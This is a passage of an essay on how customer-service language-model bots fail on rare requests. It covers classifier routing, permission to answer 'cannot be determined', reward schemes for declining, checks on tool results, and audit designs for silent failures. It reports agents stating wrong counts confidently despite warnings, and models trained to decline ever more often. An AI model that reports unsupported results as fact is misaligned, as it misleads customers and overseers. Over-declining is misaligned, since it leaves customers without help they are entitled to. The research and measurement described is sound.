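Rare requests face a stricter limit, which *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies to the diagnosis of rare diseases. If a model would be right on a share p of cases and answers a share c of them, at most p/c of its answers can be right, because declining some cases doesn't make the model right on any others. The best of eight small language models named the right disease first in 4.6% of very rare cases, so if it answered 10% of them, at most 46% of its answers could be right, even with perfect confidence scores. Much larger models got 16–22% right, so the limit wouldn't constrain them if they answered 10% of cases. When a bot almost never handles some kind of request correctly, the company has to improve the bot or let it decline nearly every time.

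### Sending uncertain messages to a language model

A company can keep its classifier for common requests and use a language model only for difficult ones. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes UDRIL, a system that Telepathy Labs built around the classifier in its own live bot. It works in four steps:

1. A small relative of BERT ranks the company's intents for each message.
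2. A second program measures how much the message differs from the training messages, which gives an uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the bot acts on the classifier's first choice.
4. Otherwise, a language model with 8 billion parameters reads descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and picks one of them or "out of scope".

The team used no real out-of-scope messages to teach the language model to decline. They trained it on five messages per intent, pairing each message once with the classifier's top three intents and once with three wrong intents. For the wrong intents, the right response was "out of scope".

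The table shows results for the three live bots whose messages Arora and colleagues collected. The first two columns of figures come from the strictest of three thresholds, which sends the most messages to the language model. The last column covers all three.

| Live bot | Out-of-scope detected | Right intent, when there was one | Out-of-scope messages that reached the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
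| Fitness supplements | 74% | 83% | 70–96% |
| Mattresses | 84% | 76% | 84–98% |
| Online gaming | 75% | 56% | 79–98% |

Mistral 7B on its own, a language model of similar size, detected less than half of each bot's out-of-scope messages. UDRIL's average F1 score was 0.76, slightly above the 0.75 of the much larger Claude 3 Haiku. Sending every message to the language model brought no further gain.

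The first stage is the weak point because it cannot decline a message. If an out-of-scope message looks familiar, the classifier keeps it and makes a false match. At the loosest threshold, this happened to 30% of the out-of-scope messages to the fitness bot. The message about Mr Hale is at risk of a false match because it shares many words with ordinary requests for neighbour delivery.

A company also has to choose the right kind of score. Jiang and colleagues distinguish whether the top option is right from whether any option is. The gap between the two highest scores helps with the first question. But when the researchers removed the relevant documents from a search test, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no right answer remained. In the earlier example, "deliver to a neighbour" scored 0.55 and "change delivery address" 0.30, which suggests a clear winner even though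 the customer wants the opposite. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a company can't tell from unlabelled scores alone whether switching to the gap would help, so it needs labelled messages, including out-of-scope ones.

### Allowing and rewarding "cannot be determined"

An agent can also understand a request and then fail because a tool returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. They made the catalogue software return plausible but wrong counts, for example by ignoring one of the conditions.

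Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. A warning that the count had failed a consistency check only reduced this to 70.1%. The agents took the warning into account but still gave a number. With an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

When agents received a warning, a short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the instruction, the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Newer models also varied, from 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Without a warning, the same instruction had almost no effect (73.3% of answers were wrong), because a wrong count looks just like a right one. Permission therefore helps only when the agent has some evidence that something is wrong.

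Developers can also train models by rewarding them for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading by training the same models under two scoring rules. Both rules gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first rule also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the second gave 0. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with documents to consult.

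| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| "I don't know" scores −1 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | 44% | 19% | 37% |

Changing that one score prevented 29 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 8 right ones. The second rule is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as declining to answer. This is good evidence that scoring affects how much a model guesses, at least for small models.

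It doesn't make the remaining answers trustworthy on hard questions. On the hardest of the four sets, the model trained under the second rule still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones (16% against 15%) and declined the rest. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar result on PopQA, a test with many questions about little-known subjects. Training a model to express uncertainty raised the accuracy of its attempted answers from 22% to 40%, so most of them were still wrong. The training can also make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed score for declining can push a model to decline more and more early in training, without recovering later.

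### Checking results against the data

In the most effective design that Dip and colleagues studied, the ordinary software that runs the agent's tool calls makes the decision instead of the model. It checks each result against a condition that must hold in a working system. For example, a filtered count and its complement must add up to the total.

Suppose an agent at a parcel depot asks how many of today's parcels need a signature. The right answer is 30, but the system ignores the signature condition and returns 120, the count of all today's parcels. The software then requests two more counts, one of today's parcels that don't need a signature and one of all today's parcels. A working system would return 30 and 90 for the two groups, which add up to the total of 120. If this system ignores the condition again, it returns 120 for each group, and these add up to 240 instead of 120.

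The software repeats this test for every condition in the request. If the count fails twice, the software removes it and tells the agent to try another way or to answer that the count can't be determined. After that, it accepts only a count that passes the test.

This cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, and no model's rate was above 4%. The agents mostly declined to answer instead, and their right answers in runs with a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On tasks without a fault, they were right as often as before.

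Since most tool calls work, Dip and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Without the guard, agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With the full guard, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Per 1,000 tasks, the guard would prevent about 200 wrong answers and lose about 30 right ones. The confidence threshold in the simulation by Yona and colleagues lost about 390 right answers to prevent 200 wrong ones. The tasks are very different, but the comparison shows how much better the trade-off can be when a test almost never rejects a right answer.

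A check can also lead an agent to the right answer. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research databases, often because the database ignored a misnamed filter. When they gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong for nine such databases, 89.8% of runs ended in a wrong count and 3.5% in a right one. With the guard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% right. A much simpler check did just as well on its own. It rejects any filter name that isn't on the database's published list, so the agent can correct its request.

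The guard is weaker against faults that its designers didn't anticipate. On six fault types that they added later, it cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5% and also halved the right answers. On the retail part of τ-bench, the test closest to customer service, it did no better than simpler methods because most of the planted faults didn't affect the task.

Customer service agents also change company records, and software can check each change before it is made. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes software that reads the records before each change and compares the change with a written rule, such as one on when a customer may cancel a booking. The software blocks forbidden changes and tells the agent why. On the airline part of τ²-bench, this prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which an agent would have left the records wrong.

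Software can read the record again after a change. If the agent drafts a message telling the customer that the parcel is no longer going to Mr Hale's address, the software can look up the parcel's destination before sending the message. Dip and colleagues suggest this kind of check but didn't test it. Customers may have done the same checking in the simulated telecom cases, where false successes were rare.

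### Should a model say how sure it is?

A model could give its best answer and say how sure it is, instead of either answering without a warning or declining. Yona and colleagues argue for this in a May 2026 paper. If a model would get 60% of a group of questions right but declines them all, customers lose those correct answers. If it answers with a suitable warning, they still get those answers and know to check what the model says.

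Yona and colleagues define a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its repeated answers to the same question that are compatible with it. If seven out of ten are compatible, its confidence is 70%, and its wording is faithful if a reader would also give the answer about a 70% chance of being true. They expect faithful wording to be easier to achieve than error detection, because it depends only on the model's own state, not on whether the answer is true.

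Current models are poor at matching their wording to their confidence. They typically score 0.5–0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence and 1 is a perfect match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason doesn't solve the problem by itself, and that prompts designed to make models' wording more faithful don't carry over to reasoning models.

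Even a perfectly faithful model would make what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", where it consistently gives the same wrong answer. These mistakes may be especially common on rare requests. According to Badhe and colleagues, as facts become rarer, models' confidence doesn't fall in proportion to their accuracy.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four models suggest toys based on what Amazon users had bought. About half of the suggested titles weren't in the catalogue. For users interested in popular toys, 52% of Mistral Large's suggestions were in the catalogue. For users interested in less popular toys, only 28% were, but the model's stated confidence hardly changed. Withholding the suggestions with the lowest confidence reduced the share outside the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points across all models, catalogues and thresholds,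 and sometimes increased it.

Ravikumar suspects that the models rated how good each suggestion was instead of whether it was in the catalogue. On another dataset, of local businesses, Llama's share of invalid suggestions fell from 12.9% to 1.5% when the prompt referred to the catalogue. But a shop can look up each suggestion in its own catalogue, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence here.

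Faithful wording is most useful when a system is giving information rather than taking an action. A customer who reads "I think we return parcels worth more than €500 to the depot, but I'm not certain" can ask someone. But an agent can't partly cancel an insurance policy, so if it is uncertain about an action, it should look something up, ask, or hand over to a person. Yona and colleagues also want agents to use their uncertainty this way.

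### What each design costs

The table compares the costs. The figures for right answers lost come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| Design | Right answers lost | Delay | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | About half of "out of scope" verdicts were wrong on Telepathy Labs' own data | Up to a few seconds, for uncertain messages only | Label messages, describe each intent, set a threshold |
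| Permission after a warning | About 3 points on tasks without a fault | 27 seconds per task with a fault for the warning alone, against 9 without it | Write one instruction, and a check to trigger the warning |
| Rewarding "I don't know" | 8 points compared with training that penalises it | Little or none | Train the model on questions with known answers |
| Checks on counts | About 3 points if a quarter of tasks have a fault | 19 seconds per task with a fault, against 9 without the checks | Write a check for each kind of request to a tool |

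Telepathy Labs' figure comes from a run in which the language model read every message. The model detected 70% of the out-of-scope messages, but only 51% of the messages it flagged were out of scope.

Routing is cheap to run. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) estimates that classifying the emotion in a million messages a month costs about $10 with small classifiers, $99–170 with a language model alone and $61–85 with a combination of the two. Rodrigues and Vas found that a trained classifier was about a thousand times faster than a language model. A customer with a common request therefore notices no delay, while one with an unusual request may wait a second or two.

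Checks take more work. Dip and colleagues looked at 84 documented operations in 13 public databases and judged that 61 allowed an exact check. Those 61 include none of the five operations that change data, the kind that matters most when a bot issues refunds or redirects parcels.

All these designs also decline more requests, and somebody has to handle those. If the bot offers no way to reach a person, as at the Bank of Montreal, an honest "cannot be determined" leaves the customer without help.

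### Rare requests that none of the designs covers

A rare request that looks like a common one may never trigger any of these safeguards. If the classifier labels a message as a neighbour delivery request with high confidence, it won't pass the message on. An agent that interprets the message the same way, with equal confidence, has no reason to decline. A check will then confirm that the agent arranged the delivery correctly, because the software compares the action with the records, not with what the customer meant.

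Dip and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap when they re-examined 60 wrong answers that had got past the guard. In 38 of them, the agent had queried the database with a different question from the user's, and the database had returned consistent answers. In another 14, the agent had left out one of the conditions. No check that relies only on the database's own answers can detect such errors.

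Private rules cause a similar problem. Software can enforce the rule about parcels worth more than €500 only if somebody has written it down and kept it up to date. If the company changed the limit to €300 last week and nobody updated the check, the software will approve the wrong action. An answer that leaves out an exception can also pass the check. Someone who knows the current rules has to compare what the customer requested with what they received to find these failures.

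## What measurements of production errors would settle the question?

A company could settle the question for its own bot by running the same past requests through the old and new systems and checking every outcome against its records. This can't show whether customers notice errors, so the company would also have to follow up on real conversations weeks later. T-Tech's live test comes close to this, but it didn't separate rare requests from common ones, and each customer used only one of the two systems.

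### Running the same requests through both systems

The company first groups a year of incoming messages by kind of request and counts each kind. Before anyone sees a result, it divides the kinds into frequency bands, such as common (at least 1 in 1,000 messages) and rare (all others). People have to do at least some of the grouping, because the old classifier would probably count the message about Mr Hale as an ordinary neighbour delivery.

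The replay then has five steps:

1. Draw requests at random within each band, including those that led to a fallback and those where the customer gave up.
2. In a copy of the company's systems, restore the rules and customer records as they stood when the message arrived. Give both bots the same tools and permissions.
3. Have someone who knows the rules write down the acceptable outcomes before seeing any response.
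4. Run both bots. Run the language model several times, because its output varies, and run the classifier at several thresholds, so that the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen setting.
5. Have reviewers who don't know which system answered compare the messages and the changed records with the acceptable outcomes. They code each request as correct, an admitted failure or a silent failure.

Reviewers would soon recognise the old bot by its stock phrases, so an assistant should turn each response into a plain list of what the bot told the customer, including any warning, and what the bot changed.

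The third step is necessary because an employee's original reply may not be a reliable answer key. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 past replies by T-Tech employees. They could verify only 75% of the claims from the documents and records available to the bot. The rest may still be true, since employees can see records that the bot can't.

Longer conversations are harder to replay, because the customer's second message responded to what the old bot said. A language model can play the customer, but not always convincingly. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), simulated Nubank customers wrote much more than real ones. About 89% of real customers used 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 22% of simulated ones. A request may be easier for a bot to handle when the customer explains it so fully. *Evaluating Customer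 Simulators* (2026) recommends testing simulated customers one message at a time within real conversations, and also over whole conversations. For rare requests, it may be safer to have people play the customer from a fact sheet.

The main advantage of pairing is that it shows what happened to each of the old bot's failures. The table does this for the earlier invented example of 2,000 rare requests, with the same totals but new numbers elsewhere.

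| Old bot's outcome (invented example) | New bot correct | New bot admits failure | New bot fails silently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 5 | 25 | 600 |
| Admitted failure | 830 | 40 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Silent failure | 300 | 15 | 85 | 400 |
| **Total** | **1,700** | **60** | **240** | **2,000** |

If each system served different customers, the test would produce only the totals. The middle row tests the claim that language models have mainly turned admitted failures into silent ones. In this example, 83% of the old bot's admitted failures became correct answers and 13% became silent failures.

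### Why rare requests need their own sample

The share of all requests that end in silent failure is the sum, across bands, of each band's share of traffic times its silent-failure rate, (1 − c) × s. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same formula for estimating how often a model fails in use.

Suppose common requests make up 95% of traffic and fail silently 1% of the time, while rare requests make up 5% and fail silently 20% of the time:

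0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

Of every 1,000 requests, 9.5 common ones and 10 rare ones fail silently. Rare requests make up 5% of traffic but account for just over half of silent failures.

A plain random audit of 1,000 requests would include only about 50 rare ones. The table compares that audit with one of the same size that takes 500 requests from each band. The margins of error are in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

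| Audit of 1,000 requests | Rare requests | Margin for rare rate | Margin for common rate | Margin for weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 50 | ±11 | ±0.6 | ±0.86 |
| 500 from each band | 500 | ±3.5 | ±0.9 | ±0.85 |

With the plain sample, the company would know only that the rate for rare requests is between about 9% and 31%. The divided sample narrows this to about 16–24%, and the weighted total is as precise as before.

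The company still needs a random sample to estimate how common rare requests are. If they made up 10% of traffic instead of 5%, the total would be 2.9%. The random sample in *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long records of conversation, contained only 40 messages that depended on earlier conversations. The researchers added another 364, but used only the random sample to estimate how often such messages occur.

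Companies can also review a larger share of the cases where a model was unsure, then correct for this in the calculation. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined this method with separate bands. On a set of handwritten digits with 1% errors, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. But it depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. On a breast-cancer dataset, sampling by confidence alone did slightly worse than random sampling. A study of silent failures should therefore also review plenty of confident answers.

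### Who noticed, and when?

To measure how often and how soon failures are noticed, the company can randomly assign live customers to the two systems and review a sample of conversations 90 days later. For each silent failure, reviewers check whether and when the customer came back about it, an employee corrected it, or an automatic check caught it. They then fix any failures that are still uncorrected.

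The delay before review matters because if reviewers found a wrongly cancelled policy on the first day, the company would have to tell the customer, and nobody would learn whether the customer would have noticed the error unprompted. The study should report the share of failures noticed within 7, 30 and 90 days. An average time to notice would leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, such as a cancelled policy that comes to light only when the customer makes a claim.

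Laboratory studies can't replace this measurement. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a difficult trivia question or look it up. They report that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatically confident ones. But this doesn't measure whether customers who rely on a wrong answer later discover the error.

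Reviewers should record harm in concrete terms, such as the money lost, the hours the customer spent and whether the company could undo the error, because they are likely to agree less on a general severity score. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a human coder and a panel of language models classified 18 defects. Their agreement was 0.80 on the type of defect but only 0.46 on its severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

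### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Reviewers will miss some silent failures. Capture–recapture, a method for counting animals, can estimate how many they miss. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) says that Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and that it works for any search that two people make separately.

Suppose two independent checks go through the same conversations. Check A finds 60 errors, check B finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 60 errors, so its detection rate seems to be about one third. If B finds a third of all errors and found 50, there must be about 150:

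60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together the checks found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different errors, which leaves about 60 that neither found.

The estimate is too low if both checks tend to miss the same errors, for example because both tend to pass wrong answers that are worded confidently. The table shows how 220 errors could produce the same three counts.

| Invented example | Hesitant or odd wording | Confident wording | All errors |
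|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 120 | **220** |
| Found by A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by B | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Found by both | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 31 | 99 | **130** |

Within each column, the checks are independent and the formula gives the right number. When the columns are combined, most of the overlap comes from the easy errors, which makes both checks look more thorough than they are. The company would estimate that 60 errors remain when there are 130, most of them confidently worded, and it could not detect the mistake from the three counts.

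Two model judges would be a poor choice for the two checks, because language models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged cases that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

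It is better to combine checks that work in different ways, such as a person who reads the conversation and software that compares the company's records with its rules. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a similar combination on agents' actions that were missing from every log. Two logs passed through software components that failed at the same time. An estimate from those two logs alone had a 95% interval that contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. An estimate that also used a record of the final state of the system succeeded in 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults.)

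Even different checks can miss the same error, for example when an agent carries out the wrong request correctly. Theodoro simulated logs that were more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. When the loss rate for those actions was only a fifth higher, the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, and the intervals barely widened.

False alarms bias the estimate in the other direction. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again, which makes a population look too large. If 15 of A's 60 errors were false alarms, and none of those were on B's list, the correct estimate would be 45 × 50 ÷ 20 ≈ 113 instead of 150. Reviewers therefore have to confirm each error before counting it.

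### What could distort the comparison?

**Customers may bring harder requests to a more capable bot.** This is plausible, though the studies here don't measure it. Suppose the new bot lowers the silent-failure rate from 1% to 0.8% on common requests and from 20% to 15% on rare ones, but the rare share of traffic grows from 5% to 12%. The overall rate rises from 1.95% to 2.5%, even though the bot improved on both kinds of request. The replay avoids this problem because both systems get the same requests. The company should also calculate the overall rate with the new traffic shares, since those extra failures affect real customers.

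**Companies often widen a bot's scope when they replace it.** Nubank replaced its Card Delivery agent with a Card Management agent that also handles other card requests. In the live test described by Alcobaça and colleagues, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the wider scope rather than from handling the same requests better. A study should report two sets of results, one for requests that both systems were built to handle and one for requests that only the new system covers.

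**A bot that gives up early has fewer chances to make a silent error.** In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, one system that often stalled broke a company policy in 48% of all conversations but in 63% of those it completed. A study of production errors should therefore report the silent-failure rate among attempted requests as well as among all requests.

**Reviewers make mistakes.** *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If reviewers detect a share r of real errors and wrongly flag a share f of good outcomes, a true error rate θ will appear as

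r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

With r = 90% and f = 1%, a true error rate of 1% would be measured as 1.9%, and a true rate of 20% as 18.8%. In the worked example, the total measured error rate would rise from 1.95% to 2.7%, and the share from rare requests would fall from 51% to 34%. A few false alarms on common requests could therefore make rare requests seem to cause a smaller share of the errors than they do. A second reviewer should check every flagged case and a sample of the others.

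Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) had a language model assess 1,507 security tasks twice, and the two assessments agreed on 93%. When experts checked a sample of the cases where they agreed, without seeing the labels, the experts corrected two.

If the company uses a model judge to save time, it has to measure the judge's errors separately for each bot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rates can depend on the conversations it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another.

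**Reliability differs between users.** *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, November 2026) argues that a model has no single reliability, because the chance of failure depends on what a group of users asks and needs. At the rates in the worked example, the company's average silent failure rate is 1.95%, but a customer who asks only common questions meets a silent failure 1% of the time, while someone settling a dead relative's affairs, with half their requests in the rare band, meets one 10.5% of the time.

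The value of fixing a fault also depends on how the software is used. Zhao cites an old study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A company that counts how many kinds of rare request its bot can now handle could therefore misjudge how many customers benefit.

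Zhao also warns that test results are often linked. If one outdated document causes 30 wrong answers, those answers provide much less information than 30 separate errors, and margins of error calculated the usual way will be too narrow. The study should include only a few requests from any one customer or incident, and its margins of error should account for shared causes.

### Which results would support which side?

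The company should decide which results would support each side before it runs the study. The table shows three possible results for 1,000 rare requests. The old bot has the same success and failure rates as in the earlier example.

| Invented results per 1,000 rare requests | Old bot | New bot: failures mostly removed | New bot: failures mostly hidden | New bot: both partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
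| Correct | 300 | 900 | 450 | 700 |
| Admitted failures | 500 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Silent failures | 200 | 60 | 500 | 250 |
| Silent failures unnoticed after 90 days | 60 | 30 | 400 | 200 |
| Old bot's 500 admitted failures that became correct | – | 450 | 120 | 340 |
| Old bot's 500 admitted failures that became silent | – | 25 | 340 | 130 |

The defenders of language models would be right if the new bot removed more than half of the old bot's failures without increasing the number that go unnoticed, even if most of the remaining failures went unnoticed. The second column of results meets both conditions, with failures falling from 700 to 100 and unnoticed failures from 60 to 30.

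The critics would be right if, of the requests the old bot admitted it couldn't handle, the new bot answered more wrongly than correctly, and if most of those wrong answers went unnoticed. In the third column, the new bot gives more correct answers than the old one, but 340 customers who used to be told "I don't understand" now get a wrong answer.

In the last column, total failures fall from 700 to 300, but silent failures more than triple. The new bot has 450 fewer admitted failures and 50 more silent ones, so it does more harm overall only if a silent failure is more than nine times as harmful as an admitted one. The records of money and time lost would show whether the difference is that large.

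The result could also depend on how rare a request is and what makes it rare. For example, the new bot might solve nearly all requests with rare wording but silently break private rules more often than the old one. A single figure for all rare requests would hide this, so reviewers should also note what made each request rare.

None of these results would show that pretraining caused the change, because the new bot may also have better documents, instructions and training on the company's conversations. To test the effect of pretraining, the company could add a third system with the same tools, documents and later training, but with a language model that had much less pretraining. The difference between the two language models' results would be a better estimate of what broad pretraining contributes.

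The company also needs a rule for random variation. Zhao gives the example of a support bot that a company accepts only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. If the estimate is 1.8% but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, the bot doesn't pass, but it hasn't been shown to fail either, so the company needs more data. Once developers have used the test requests to fix the bot, they need new ones for the next assessment, because good results on the old ones no longer show how it handles unfamiliar requests.

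### What could a smaller study show?

Companies usually publish other measures, such as the gains in customer satisfaction that Gupta and colleagues report for five Nubank agents. Alcobaça and colleagues also report the share of sessions in which the customer didn't ask for a person. In their simulations, one candidate model failed a check on retrieving information about a card's status in 35% of conversations, compared with 2% for the model it was to replace. The team improved the candidate's instructions, and in the live test more customers finished without asking for a person, while satisfaction stayed about the same. Neither live measure shows how often the new model still gave a wrong status.

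The companies don't explain why they leave out silent failures, but several reasons are likely. Many probably don't know how many they have, because finding out requires experts to check conversations that looked successful. Requests about deaths, debts or illness are also hard to publish without identifying someone. A published rate of wrong account changes could help a competitor or a customer's lawyer. A company that measures carefully may also look worse than one that only counts complaints.

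A smaller study could avoid some of these obstacles. *DialFork* (2026), which tests whether conversational agents follow procedures, calculates that about 380 conversations are enough to estimate any rate to within 5 percentage points. A company could replay 380 rare requests through both bots, have two experts check the outcomes and publish only the counts. That would easily distinguish the silent-failure rates in the three invented results (6%, 25% and 50%) and show how the new bot handled the requests that the old bot reported failing.

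Outside researchers could do something similar without access to a company's logs. They could open accounts, place real orders, send the same unusual requests to several companies' bots, and see what happens to the parcels. They would know what they had asked for, so they could recognise an error that looks correct in the company's records. But they couldn't calculate a weighted total without knowing how common such requests are, and they couldn't measure how often ordinary customers notice these errors.

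Neither study could rule out occasional ruinous errors. Even if reviewers found none in 380 rare requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.
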